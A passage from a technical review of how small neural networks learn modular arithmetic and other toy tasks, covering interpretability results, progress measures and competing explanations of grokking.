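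These results show that mechanistic knowledge can shorten proofs about the simplest kind of transformer. Gross and colleagues add that they could not find a much shorter proof for the copying step, and that the proofs brought no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

### The layer of neurons as a sum of rectangles

Modular addition is harder to treat this way because its networks have a layer of neurons. Yip and colleagues worked out what this layer does in a variant with the attention fixed at one half for each number, which leads the networks to learn the Pizza algorithm. They trained these transformers on addition modulo 59.

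With fixed attention, the heads cannot multiply waves together. They can only average the two points on the circle, and the average of two such points is

½ (cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

Apart from the factor in front, this is a point at the angle w(a+b)/2, halfway between the angles of the two numbers. The algorithm needs w(a+b), so the neurons have to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues had run the model on every input and confirmed that the neurons do this, and Yip and colleagues explained how.

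Each neuron in a group of one frequency has a phase φ. Leaving aside the factor in front, its activation is cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ) where this is positive, and zero elsewhere. Its weight to the answer c is close to cos(wc + 2φ), with twice the input phase. Adding up the contributions of many neurons whose phases cover the circle approximates an integral over φ. To evaluate it, write θ for w(a+b)/2 + φ. The output weight then becomes

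cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)) = cos 2θ · cos(w(a+b−c)) + sin 2θ · sin(w(a+b−c)).

The activation is cos θ for θ between −π/2 and π/2. Over that range the part with sin 2θ cancels, because it has opposite signs at θ and −θ. What remains is

cos(w(a+b−c)) · ∫ cos θ cos 2θ dθ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)).

This is the score the network needs for every candidate answer. The result is the same when the factor in front is negative, because turning the point by half a circle changes 2θ by a full turn. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under a curve, as when approximating an integral in introductory calculus. The rectangle's height is the curve's height at the neuron's phase, and the size of the neuron's weights gives its width.

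If the explanation is right, the weights should have output phases that are twice the input phases, and the phases should cover the circle. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the doubling holds almost exactly for frequency 12, with an R² (the share of the variation that the relation explains) above 0.99. The phases are spread around the circle nearly as unevenly as a random scatter, with gaps between neighbours that average 0.054 radians and have a standard deviation of 0.049. There are enough neurons that this unevenness matters little. Across all inputs, Yip and colleagues found that the sum of rectangles differed from the integral by only 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency.

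They then bounded this error from the weights alone. The curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so its height anywhere in a rectangle differs from the height at the neuron's phase by at most twice the distance. Adding up these possible errors takes one pass through the neurons and covers all inputs at once:

| Key frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
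| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

A bound below 100% means that the explanation captures some of the layer's behaviour without the layer having to be run. The bounds are still ten or more times too large, for a reason similar to the one Gross and colleagues ran into. Rectangles that overlap in one place and leave a gap next to it produce errors that partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues found no way to account for this cancellation with little computation. Their calculation also covers only the absolute-value half of the neurons' operation (the other half is linear and easy to treat separately). It bounds the error of one layer and doesn't prove an accuracy for the whole network.

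They repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, the main input and output frequencies agreed for every neuron they considered. Of these 100, 78 clearly showed phase doubling at all their key frequencies, and 54 had reasonably even coverage of the circle. The 100 networks gave 358 combinations of network and frequency, and 82% of these had actual errors below 10%. The account therefore describes most, but not all, of the networks they trained. It also doesn't directly cover the network modulo 113, where some of the heads multiply and the neurons receive different inputs.

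### Networks whose rule the solver does not know

Nanda and colleagues knew that their network had learned addition and only had to find out how. A harder test is to give researchers a trained network without telling them what task it learned. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper reviewed two such tests that he had set in February 2023. One network sorted MNIST's images of handwritten digits into two classes. The other, a one-layer transformer, sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. Casper had made up both labeling rules, and the challenge was to recover them from the networks.

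Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, found that the rule puts an image in class 1 if it closely resembles either one particular handwritten 1 or its negative, in which light and dark are swapped. All other images go into class 0. In the network's layer of 200 neurons, they identified 48 that detect the 1, 31 that detect its negative and 121 that do nothing. Their rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. The network agrees with the true labels on only 95.6% of test images, so one would not expect a perfect match. Casper confirmed the solution.

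They tested the mechanism with causal scrubbing, a stricter kind of ablation. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on a different image, chosen so that their hypothesis predicted a similar value. If the hypothesis is right, these swaps should not affect the network's answers. With all neurons swapped at once, 93% to 94% of the answers stayed the same. Setting neurons to zero had been misleading because the detectors for the negative image push the score below zero when they are inactive. Zeroing them moved almost every image into class 1.

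Casper had supplied four hints, including the image of the 1, so the test was not completely blind. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found the rule after noticing that this image lay at the extreme end of a pattern in the network's activations.

The transformer in the second challenge had trained on half of the pairs and classified 97% of the other half correctly, with its mistakes concentrated near the curved parts of the boundary between the classes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it assigns its labels but did not recover Casper's rule. They argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from the network, because the network had not learned it. Casper accepted this as a solution with some reservations. If Heimersheim and Hobbhahn are right, reverse engineering revealed what the network does, which differs from the rule it was meant to learn. Modular addition is convenient by comparison,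 because a network with perfect accuracy has learned a function that the researcher already knows.

Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* has since offered more exercises of this kind, as monthly puzzles built on small trained networks. Solvers are told the task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten, and only have to find the network's algorithm.

### Smaller networks that remain unexplained

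In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had funded the work on compact proofs, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of even smaller networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. As of January 2026, the largest one that ARC considered more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Its researchers had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, without success.

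ARC requires an explanation to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights. It compares this estimate with one obtained by running the network on random inputs and counting errors. A good explanation should do at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation. Unlike a compact proof, an explanation need not guard against the worst case, and its estimate may be slightly too high or too low.

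One successful explanation is of a network with 10 parameters that reads two numbers and has to identify the smaller one. The difference between its two logits is made up of flat pieces that meet along lines. ARC's researchers worked out these pieces from the weights and found that in two regions the slopes for the two numbers agree to about one part in 2,000. The mismatch implies an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this precisely by random sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

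The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers one at a time and gives the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers could explain 5 of its 16 neurons. One approximately stores the largest number up to the previous step, and another stores how far the latest number exceeds that maximum. Others compute the maximum with one position left out. Using this idea, the researchers built a 22-neuron network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy.

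The hand-built network solves the task better than the trained one but doesn't explain how the trained one works. Most of the remaining 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that match nothing in the hand-built version, and the small errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC would regard even an estimate that only matched random sampling on this network as a major breakthrough. ARC has since opened a contest on estimating the outputs of networks with random weights.

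### Rival explanations of the same network

More than one explanation may pass the same tests. Yip and colleagues found an example in their own networks. The Pizza algorithm predicts logits of the form |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)), while the Clock algorithm predicts cos(w(a+b−c)) alone. When both formulas were fitted to the logits of a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula had an R² of 0.86 and the Clock formula 0.98. The outputs suggested that the network ran the Clock algorithm, although its attention heads cannot do the multiplication that algorithm requires.

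Yip and colleagues resolved the conflict by looking inside the layer of neurons. When they isolated the contribution of the absolute values, the Pizza formula had an R² of 0.99 and the Clock formula 0.85. The difference comes from a weaker second wave in the neurons, at twice the main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)). The Pizza algorithm is weakest when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then near the centre and has no clear direction. In these cases, the extra term is positive and strengthens the right answer. The network therefore uses the Pizza method with a correction for its main weakness, and the combined output looks like a Clock's.

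In the network modulo 113, the Clock formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits, but a network with a different mechanism scored even higher on a comparable test. So this fit alone can't establish that the modulo 113 network uses the Clock algorithm. The stronger evidence is that two of its heads multiply waves, which the networks with fixed attention cannot do.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied the problem systematically in networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation of certain kinds. The networks computed logical functions of a few inputs. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started from candidate algorithms and looked for matching activations, several algorithms passed the same causal tests on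 the same network. Casper's transformer may be another case, since *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2* analysed it separately and gave a considerably different account from Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. Any explanation that reliably predicts or changes a network's behaviour is enough for those purposes, but finding out which algorithm the network really uses takes tests that rule out rival algorithms, as isolating the absolute values did for the Pizza networks.

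### What "fully reverse-engineered" can mean

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm that their networks learned. That is a narrower claim than having explained everything in the networks. At least six different standards are in use:

| Standard | How far researchers have met it |
|---|---|
| A short formula reproduces the network's answers | Met for the network modulo 113 and, with other key frequencies, for the four trained alongside it |
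| Every part of the network has a known role | Mostly met for that network, except for 79 neurons and a small remainder in the logits |
| The weights explain how the neurons transform their inputs | Met approximately for most networks modulo 59 with fixed attention |
| The explanation proves a high accuracy without running every input | Met for finding the largest of four numbers, but for modular addition only the error of one layer has a bound |
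| The explanation estimates accuracy as efficiently as random sampling | Met for a network with 10 parameters and roughly for one with 32 |
| No rival explanation passes the same tests | Not established for any of these networks, and false for some very small ones |

A network's size poorly predicts which of these standards it can meet. The transformer trained on addition modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights, about 500 times as many as the ARC network that is hard to explain. The transformer's weights follow the symmetry of a clock face, so a Fourier transform reduces them to a handful of waves. No comparable tool is known for the ARC network's task, finding the second largest of ten numbers. Nanda has said that a small model and a clean algorithmic task made the modular addition network unusually easy to interpret.

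## What changes inside the network before test accuracy rises?

After memorizing its training pairs, the network trained on addition modulo 113 shows no visible improvement in test accuracy for about 8,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues found that it gradually builds the circuit for the Clock algorithm during this plateau, rather than drifting at random until it happens on weights that generalize. The idea of looking for hidden progress came from work on a different task.

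### Hidden progress in learning parities

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parity. The input is a list of n entries, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k from the examples. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. The product of a triple with two of the right entries matches the label half the time, no more often than that of a triple with none. In most of their networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly. The networks received new examples at every step, so memorization did not cause this plateau.

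None of a million training runs succeeded almost at once, though a few would have if training were a random search. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples the network received.

Barak and colleagues traced the progress to the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights. They proved that, for certain starting weights, the average gradient at the first step is slightly different for the relevant entries than for the others. Training then amplifies the difference.

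One idealized network is simple enough to solve exactly. It divides the entries into k groups with one relevant entry each, computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. If all weights start at 1, only the relevant weights change, and they share a value w that grows according to

dw/dt = w^(k−1).

For k = 3, the solution is w = 1/(1 − t). With 1,000 entries in each group, w has grown from 1 to 10 by t = 0.9, but the error is still about 49% because one weight of 10 is small compared with the combined total of 999 weights of 1. By t = 0.99, w is 100 and the error is about 0.2%. Although the weight grows smoothly throughout, nearly all of the visible improvement happens in the last tenth of the time.

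Barak and colleagues use the term "progress measure" for a number computed from the state of training that predicts how long training will take to succeed. In ordinary networks, they tracked the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This measure grew gradually while loss and accuracy were flat, and it followed a different curve when they trained on noise. They also observed grokking on sparse parity when they limited the training set and used weight decay.

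### Four measures for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues required a progress measure to change before the sudden improvement, vary more smoothly, and be causally linked to it. They based two such measures on the circuit they had found and also tracked two simpler quantities.

Restricted loss measures how well a snapshot of the network would do with the circuit alone. It is the loss calculated from the snapshot's logits after removing everything except the constant term and the 20 products of waves at the five key frequencies. A network that only memorizes has a high restricted loss. Restricted loss falls once the circuit produces usable answers, even if the rest of the network still outweighs them in the full logits.

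To calculate excluded loss, one makes the opposite deletion, removing only the key frequencies, and measures the loss on the training pairs, so no unseen examples are needed. A memorizing network's logits should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing the five key ones does little damage, whereas a network that relies on the circuit can no longer answer correctly. If excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays flat, the network still fits the training pairs but increasingly uses the circuit to do so.

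The Gini coefficient measures how far a few frequencies dominate a matrix. It is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if only one is present. If five of 56 frequencies were equally strong and the rest were zero, it would be 0.91. Nanda and colleagues computed it for the embedding and for the matrix that maps neurons to logits. Networks trained with weight decay typically have a high coefficient, but generalization doesn't require one. Networks trained with 50% dropout instead had coefficients of only 0.20 to 0.26 for the embedding, though they got more than 99.95% of test pairs right.

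The last quantity is the sum of squared weights, which weight decay pushes down. Computing it requires no knowledge of the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues argue that the finished circuit fits the training data with smaller weights than memorization does, so the sum should fall as the circuit replaces it.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

These curves divide the main training run into three phases:

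| Measure | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls | stays low | stays low |
| Test loss | high | high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | – | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

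The circuit thus forms during the plateau, and test accuracy jumps when the network sheds the weights it had used for memorizing.

A network can contain a working circuit and still get most unseen pairs wrong, because the memorizing weights also contribute to the logits, and on unseen pairs they add noise to the circuit's output. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in snapshots from the plateau, accuracy improved.

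A simple model shows why accuracy then rises so steeply. Suppose the circuit makes the right answer's logit higher than each of the 112 others by L, and the memorizing weights add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit. The right answer then has the highest logit about 1% of the time when L is 0, 8% when L is 1, 50% when L is 2.5, and 99% when L is 5. So as L grows steadily relative to the noise, accuracy stays low for a long time and then jumps.

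The lead can grow because the circuit gets stronger or because the noise shrinks. Both seem to happen during cleanup. Restricted loss is still falling then, so the circuit is still improving while the network removes the memorizing weights. The boundary at epoch 9,400 is therefore less sharp than the phase names suggest.

A network trained without weight decay never grokked, and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that no circuit formed. This is a useful control, but Nanda and colleagues show only one such run. In a two-layer transformer that did generalize, excluded loss again changed fairly smoothly before test loss fell.

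All five networks trained from different starting points went through the same phases. Each finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found the same contrast in 30 transformers of this design trained on arithmetic modulo 97. All 30 fitted their training data within 250 steps, but the 29 that generalized reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between step 6,500 and step 21,000.

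### Measures that depend on hindsight

Nanda and colleagues identified the five key frequencies in the finished network, then used them to compute restricted loss for earlier snapshots. They could not have computed it during training, because the frequencies differ from one run to the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes this procedure as typical for progress measures and grokking as the setting where it has worked most completely.

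Nanda and colleagues partly avoid the problem by deleting each of the 56 frequencies in turn, calculating the excluded loss each time and taking the highest value. The curves were broadly similar to the originals. This version works without knowing which frequencies the network will settle on, but it still requires knowing that the network computes with waves.

Furuta and colleagues propose two measures that also need no list of key frequencies. Fourier Frequency Density is the share of sine and cosine components that are more than half as large as the largest one. Fourier Coefficient Ratio is the smaller of the sine and cosine components at each frequency divided by the larger, averaged over all frequencies. For addition, the density falls as the network comes to rely on a few frequencies. For multiplication, their networks used all frequencies but favoured cosines, so the ratio fell instead.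 These falls accompany the rise in test accuracy. Because the measure that falls depends on the task, one has to know in advance what kind of pattern to look for.

None of this predicts when test accuracy will jump. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general notion of a critical point that would let them predict the timing.

A quantity can also change during the plateau for reasons unrelated to generalization. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) withdraws an earlier version's claims that a signal called Fourier-basis synchronization was a cause of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the circuit. The experiment meant to establish causation had never manipulated synchronization. The signal did come before the jump in test accuracy, but so does memorization, so the timing could not distinguish the two.

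Networks that memorize but never generalize provide a better test of whether a measure predicts generalization. Mehendale and Chopra measured how periodic the hidden neurons' responses were. Periodicity rose before test accuracy did, but it also rose in every network that never generalized, so it can't be used to predict generalization. By this standard, the run without weight decay supports excluded loss as a predictor.

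The measures also transfer poorly to some other tasks. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted them to the task of deciding whether two numbers have the same parity. The plateau lasted thousands of epochs, but restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. The weight movement that Barak and colleagues had tracked levelled off early in training.

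The network's response to weight decay changed while test accuracy was still at chance. Lin and Wang briefly raised or lowered weight decay, then restored it and measured how much sooner or later the network generalized. In one run, these pulses had no consistent effect before about epoch 5,000. From then on, raising weight decay reliably made the network generalize earlier, and lowering it made it generalize later. The pattern recurred across 70 runs on three tasks, including modular addition.

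Early pulses could also lead a network to a different solution. Lin and Wang tested this by measuring test loss along a straight line between the weights of the disturbed and undisturbed networks, each taken when it first generalized. The loss could rise steeply along this line after early pulses, but the rise almost disappeared after late ones, so in those cases the two networks seemed to reach much the same solution, only at different times.

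The size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its initial plateau value on the odd-and-even task, so it doesn't explain this change. The pulses aren't a practical substitute for a progress measure either, because measuring a pulse's effect requires training each disturbed copy until it generalizes.

### Measures that need no known algorithm

Many researchers have looked for a way to measure hidden progress without first reverse-engineering the network. Most of their proposals measure some form of complexity, on the idea that a table of memorized answers is more complex than a rule.

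The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function. It measures how much freedom the weights have near a given solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above that of the solution. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the local learning coefficient, and c and m are constants.

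If the loss is w² for a single weight w, it stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. The volume of this region is proportional to ε^½, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is ¼. Each weight that affects the loss quadratically adds ½ to λ, and a weight that has no effect adds nothing, so 2λ works as an effective number of weights, and a lower λ means a simpler solution.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, estimated λ for two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs, trained on addition modulo 53, and averaged the results over 100 starting points. After the networks had memorized the training data, λ rose to a peak shortly before the jump in validation accuracy, then declined as validation accuracy climbed. Training accuracy hardly changed during this period. λ therefore tracked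 performance on unseen examples, although it was estimated from the training data alone.

Cullen and colleagues compared λ with a simpler estimate of how sharply the loss curves around the solution. The two moved together until the networks had generalized, so the curvature estimate would have tracked the jump just as well. Afterwards, λ kept falling while the curvature rose.

λ is hard to use as a warning because one can recognize a peak only after it has passed. Its final value also grows in proportion to the network's width, even though networks of every width eventually generalize, so no fixed threshold separates memorizing from generalizing. Cullen and colleagues note that their theory describes which solutions are statistically preferred, but not how training gets from one to another.

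DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured a network's complexity by its compressed size. A network that follows a simple rule should have a short description and so compress well. Ordinary compression fails on the raw weights because most of their detail is randomness left over from the start of training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore rounded the weights and replaced the matrices with simpler approximations, as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than a set tolerance. They then compressed the result with a standard program.

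When regularized networks learned addition, subtraction, multiplication or division modulo 113, their compressed size grew as they memorized the training data and fell as they generalized. Without regularization, the size stayed high and the networks never generalized. These results depend heavily on the compression method. Compressing the weights directly gave a nearly flat curve, and rounding alone missed the rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay.

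DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the fall in complexity is the central mechanism that drives grokking. Mehendale and Chopra tested a related claim about effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts strongly. To calculate it, one takes the matrix's strengths in its different directions (its singular values) as shares s₁, s₂, ... that add up to 1, and computes

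effective rank = exp( −sum over i of s_i · log s_i ).

A matrix with k equally strong directions and no others has an effective rank of k.

In their transformers, the effective rank of the weights leading into the neurons fell by about 60% in networks that generalized, compared with 15% to 23% in networks that only memorized. But the steepest fall came about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, whether the network reached it early or late, which fits the timing of the cleanup phase. The network's outputs depended on at least 27 to 53 directions in each matrix before the transition and on 8 to 13 afterwards.

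Mehendale and Chopra also tested whether low rank causes generalization by imposing it from the start of training. They limited the weights leading into the neurons to 32, 24 or 16 directions, all more than the finished solution needs, and on average the networks generalized no sooner. A similar limit on the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalizing at all. At least for rank, then, simplification follows generalization and doesn't cause it. The experiment doesn't settle whether the same holds for compressed size, which can fall for other reasons.

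Other measures differ in how early they respond:

- *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) measures how clearly the embedding vectors form loops, which suits a network that places numbers on circles. On addition modulo 197, the loops became clearer at the jump itself.
- *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) separates changes in a network's internal representation from changes in how the network reads answers off it. It reports hidden progress on several tasks without any task-specific analysis, but concedes that its measures are harder to interpret than those of Nanda and colleagues.
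- *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) proposes a signal that appears within the first 3% to 5% of training on two language-like tasks.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) compares runs that generalized with runs that did not. On addition modulo 59, its measure of dimension distinguished the two groups 100 to 200 epochs before test accuracy jumped. The measure crossed 1 close to the jump, and it did the same for addition modulo 47. This pattern appears only when the runs are aligned by when each one generalized. When the successful runs are averaged by epoch, there is no clear crossing because they generalized at such different times.

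## Why is generalization delayed, and can the delay be predicted or removed?

Measures of hidden progress show that a network keeps changing during the plateau, but they do not explain why the change takes so long. An explanation of the delay must cover both why training first reaches weights that fail on unseen pairs and what moves those weights afterwards, when the network fits its training data and the gradient is close to zero. Most researchers agree that memorizing comes first because it is quicker, but they disagree about what then moves the network away from the memorizing solution.

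### Large weights that slowly shrink

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace the delay to the length w of the vector of all the weights. They trained networks at many fixed values of w, rescaling the weights after every step to keep w constant, and recorded the training and test losses. Plotted against w, the training loss is L-shaped, high when the weights are too small to fit the data and close to zero for all larger values. The test loss is U-shaped, with its lowest point at an intermediate length w_c. A network whose weights are longer than w_c can therefore fit its training data and still do badly on test data.

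Such a network quickly finds a memorizing solution near its starting point. The training loss is flat there, so only weight decay still moves the weights. If it shrinks them at a rate γ, then w = w₀ · e^(−γt), and the network reaches w_c after

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

Halving the weight decay should double the delay. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small network to imitate another network from 100 examples, starting from weights twice the usual size. The time the small network took to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay, and without weight decay it never generalized. The time to fit the training data did not change. Networks that started with weights half the usual size generalized quickly regardless of the weight decay.

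Arithmetic tasks produce grokking even from ordinary starting weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that w_c depends on how the network represents its inputs. An ordinary starting weight norm suits a network with disordered embeddings, but is too large for one whose embeddings arrange the numbers well. The weights also grow during memorization, moving the network further from w_c.

However, it is hard to tell what a network computes from the length of its weight vector alone. In the odd-and-even task that Lin and Wang studied, the length hardly changed even though the network's response to weight decay did. Miller and colleagues also doubt that good solutions lie on a shape as simple as a spherical shell. Liu and colleagues trained a network with enlarged initial weights to predict a property of molecules, and it generalized late even without weight decay. They attributed this to implicit regularization,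 a preference for certain solutions built into the training procedure, but did not identify its source.

### A cheaper circuit that takes longer to build

Varma and colleagues explain the delay by comparing a memorizing circuit with a generalizing one. Both can produce large logits for the right answers on the training set, and they call a circuit more efficient if it does so with smaller weights. Cross-entropy rewards large logits and weight decay penalizes large weights, so training gradually shifts towards the more efficient circuit. Generalization comes late if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

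Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data, because a memorizing circuit has to store every example, whereas a circuit that computes the rule needs the same total weight for any number of examples. In a simplified picture, suppose memorizing needs m units of squared weight per example and computing the rule needs g units in total. Computing the rule then needs less squared weight than memorizing once there are more than g/m examples. This crossover is the critical dataset size.

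The theory implies that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. If training continues on only some of the original examples, fewer than the critical number, weight decay should favour memorization again. Varma and colleagues tried this and saw test accuracy fall from perfect to low, which they call ungrokking. They also predicted that near the critical number, where neither circuit has much of an advantage, a network might generalize late and only in part. They found such runs and call the effect semi-grokking. Both results are stronger evidence for the theory than a good fit to known curves, because the theory implied them before anyone had reported them.

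Networks trained on some wrong answers provide further evidence that the two solutions are separate. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on modular addition after replacing the answers to 35% of the training examples with random ones. Without regularization, the networks learned the false answers and still got nearly all of the test set right. Only some neurons had the periodic weights that the addition circuit requires. When Doshi and colleagues removed the least periodic neurons first, the network stopped giving the false answers but kept its test accuracy. Removing the most periodic neurons first had the opposite effect. In networks trained with enough weight decay, nearly all the neurons were periodic, and the networks gave the correct sum even for mislabelled training examples.

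The theory of circuit efficiency is less specific about time. It predicts which circuit eventually dominates, but it assumes that this circuit grows slowly, and Varma and colleagues offer only a tentative reason why. The theory also requires some pressure towards small weights, so it has trouble explaining runs without weight decay.

### Features that start to change late

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, published in 2023, Kumar and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't need such pressure. If a network's weights θ stay close to their starting values θ₀, its output is approximately

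f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

This is a linear model whose features, the entries of the gradient ∇f(x, θ₀), are fixed by the random starting weights, so training only decides how to combine them. It can fit a training set with features that have little to do with the task, and then it fails on new inputs. Researchers call this regime lazy. Once the weights have moved far enough, the features begin to change, and the network can find ones that suit the task.

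Multiplying the network's output by a constant controls the delay. With a factor of 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to change the output by the same amount, so the network can fit its training data while its features are still almost fixed, which is called lazy training. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated late generalization in a two-layer network that learned a polynomial by plain gradient descent with no regularization, so neither weight decay nor the Adam optimizer can explain the delay there. They expect a delay when the starting features fit the task badly, training starts out lazy, and there is enough data to generalize eventually but not immediately.

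Feature learning can't be the whole explanation either, because Miller and colleagues observed grokking in linear regression, where the features never change. Their model had two training points and four inputs: x, x², x³ and sin(100x). Only the first was relevant, but nearly all the initial weight was on the other three. The model fitted the training points early, but its validation accuracy caught up only after weight decay had shrunk the irrelevant weights. Without weight decay, the model didn't grok. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it shows that a bad starting point and a slow penalty on complexity are enough to cause grokking.

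They also lengthened the delay by appending 10 to 40 random bits to the inputs of six arithmetic tasks modulo 7. A network had to learn to ignore these bits, and the gap between fitting the training data and generalizing grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits.

### Optimizer bursts and rounding errors

Two other explanations concern how computers carry out training. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. After a network has fitted its data, the gradients are tiny, so the division magnifies them and can destabilize training. In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak and colleagues describe a cycle in which long stable stretches alternate with bursts, when the training loss spikes and the last layer's weights grow. They found that without explicit regularization, grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of these bursts.

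This is mainly a correlation, specific to adaptive optimizers like Adam, so it doesn't cover the polynomial network that Kumar and colleagues trained by plain gradient descent. The bursts may be one way to move a network out of a memorizing solution.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) attributes the delay to the loss function. It found that after overfitting, the gradient points largely in the direction that scales up all the logits. Scaling them up lowers the cross-entropy without changing any prediction, so the updates mostly make a change that can't improve test accuracy.

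If the scaling continues, the softmax runs into rounding error. In 32-bit floating point, 1 + x rounds to exactly 1 when x is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸. This happens in the softmax when the correct answer's logit exceeds another answer's by more than about 17, since e^(−17) is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. When the terms for all the other answers have been rounded away, the correct answer has a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly 0, and its logit receives no further gradient. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

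They tested both halves of the account. Replacing the softmax with a function that does not collapse in this way allowed networks to grok without regularization. Removing the part of the gradient that only scales the logits made them generalize quickly. However, the account applies only to losses computed with a softmax, so it does not cover the experiments of Doshi and colleagues, who used squared error.

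### Does grokking need weight decay?

Power and colleagues' best-known network grokked without weight decay, and Nanda and colleagues' did not. Three later studies add to the picture. Besides the work of Doshi and colleagues, they are Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, and Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*. Both of the 2026 papers are single preprints. Without weight decay, the results were:

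| Study | Network and task | Share of the table used for training | Outcome without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Two-layer transformer, division modulo 97 | 50% | Generalized, after hundreds of thousands of steps |
| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer, addition modulo 113 | 30% | Did not generalize |
| Hampton and colleagues | One-layer transformer, addition modulo 113 | 30% | 0 of 40 runs generalized within 50,000 epochs, with activations left free |
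| Doshi and colleagues | Two-layer network without attention, addition | 50%, including false answers | Near-perfect test accuracy |
| Hwang and Park | Two-layer network without attention, addition | 80% | Perfect test accuracy |

The networks that failed to generalize without weight decay were one-layer transformers trained on 30% of the table, while those that succeeded had other designs and trained on at least half of it. The results of Power and of Nanda therefore don't contradict each other. Their networks differ in depth, operation and amount of data, and any of these differences could determine whether a network needs weight decay to generalize.

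Theories based on weight length and circuit efficiency directly explain why Nanda and colleagues' network failed to generalize without weight decay, but they can explain generalization without it in Power and colleagues' experiments only by assuming some implicit pressure towards small weights. Late feature learning allows generalization without weight decay, but does not by itself explain why the features stopped improving in Nanda and colleagues' network.

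The two numerical explanations fit both results more easily. If optimizer bursts take the place of weight decay, whether a run without weight decay generalizes depends on whether bursts occur. If softmax collapse stops learning, the outcome depends on whether the network finds the rule before the collapse, and more training data would help it do so. Neither explanation has been established for these runs, and both could apply to the same network.

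Weight decay is thus one way to keep a network's weights changing after it has memorized the training data, and other methods can replace it. Doshi and colleagues found that very strong weight decay made some networks lose the rule they had learned, because their weights collapsed towards zero.

### A formula for the delay

If weight decay drives the transition, the delay should follow from how fast weight decay shrinks the weights. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) turn this into a formula in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* and test it on 293 training runs. The work is a single preprint.

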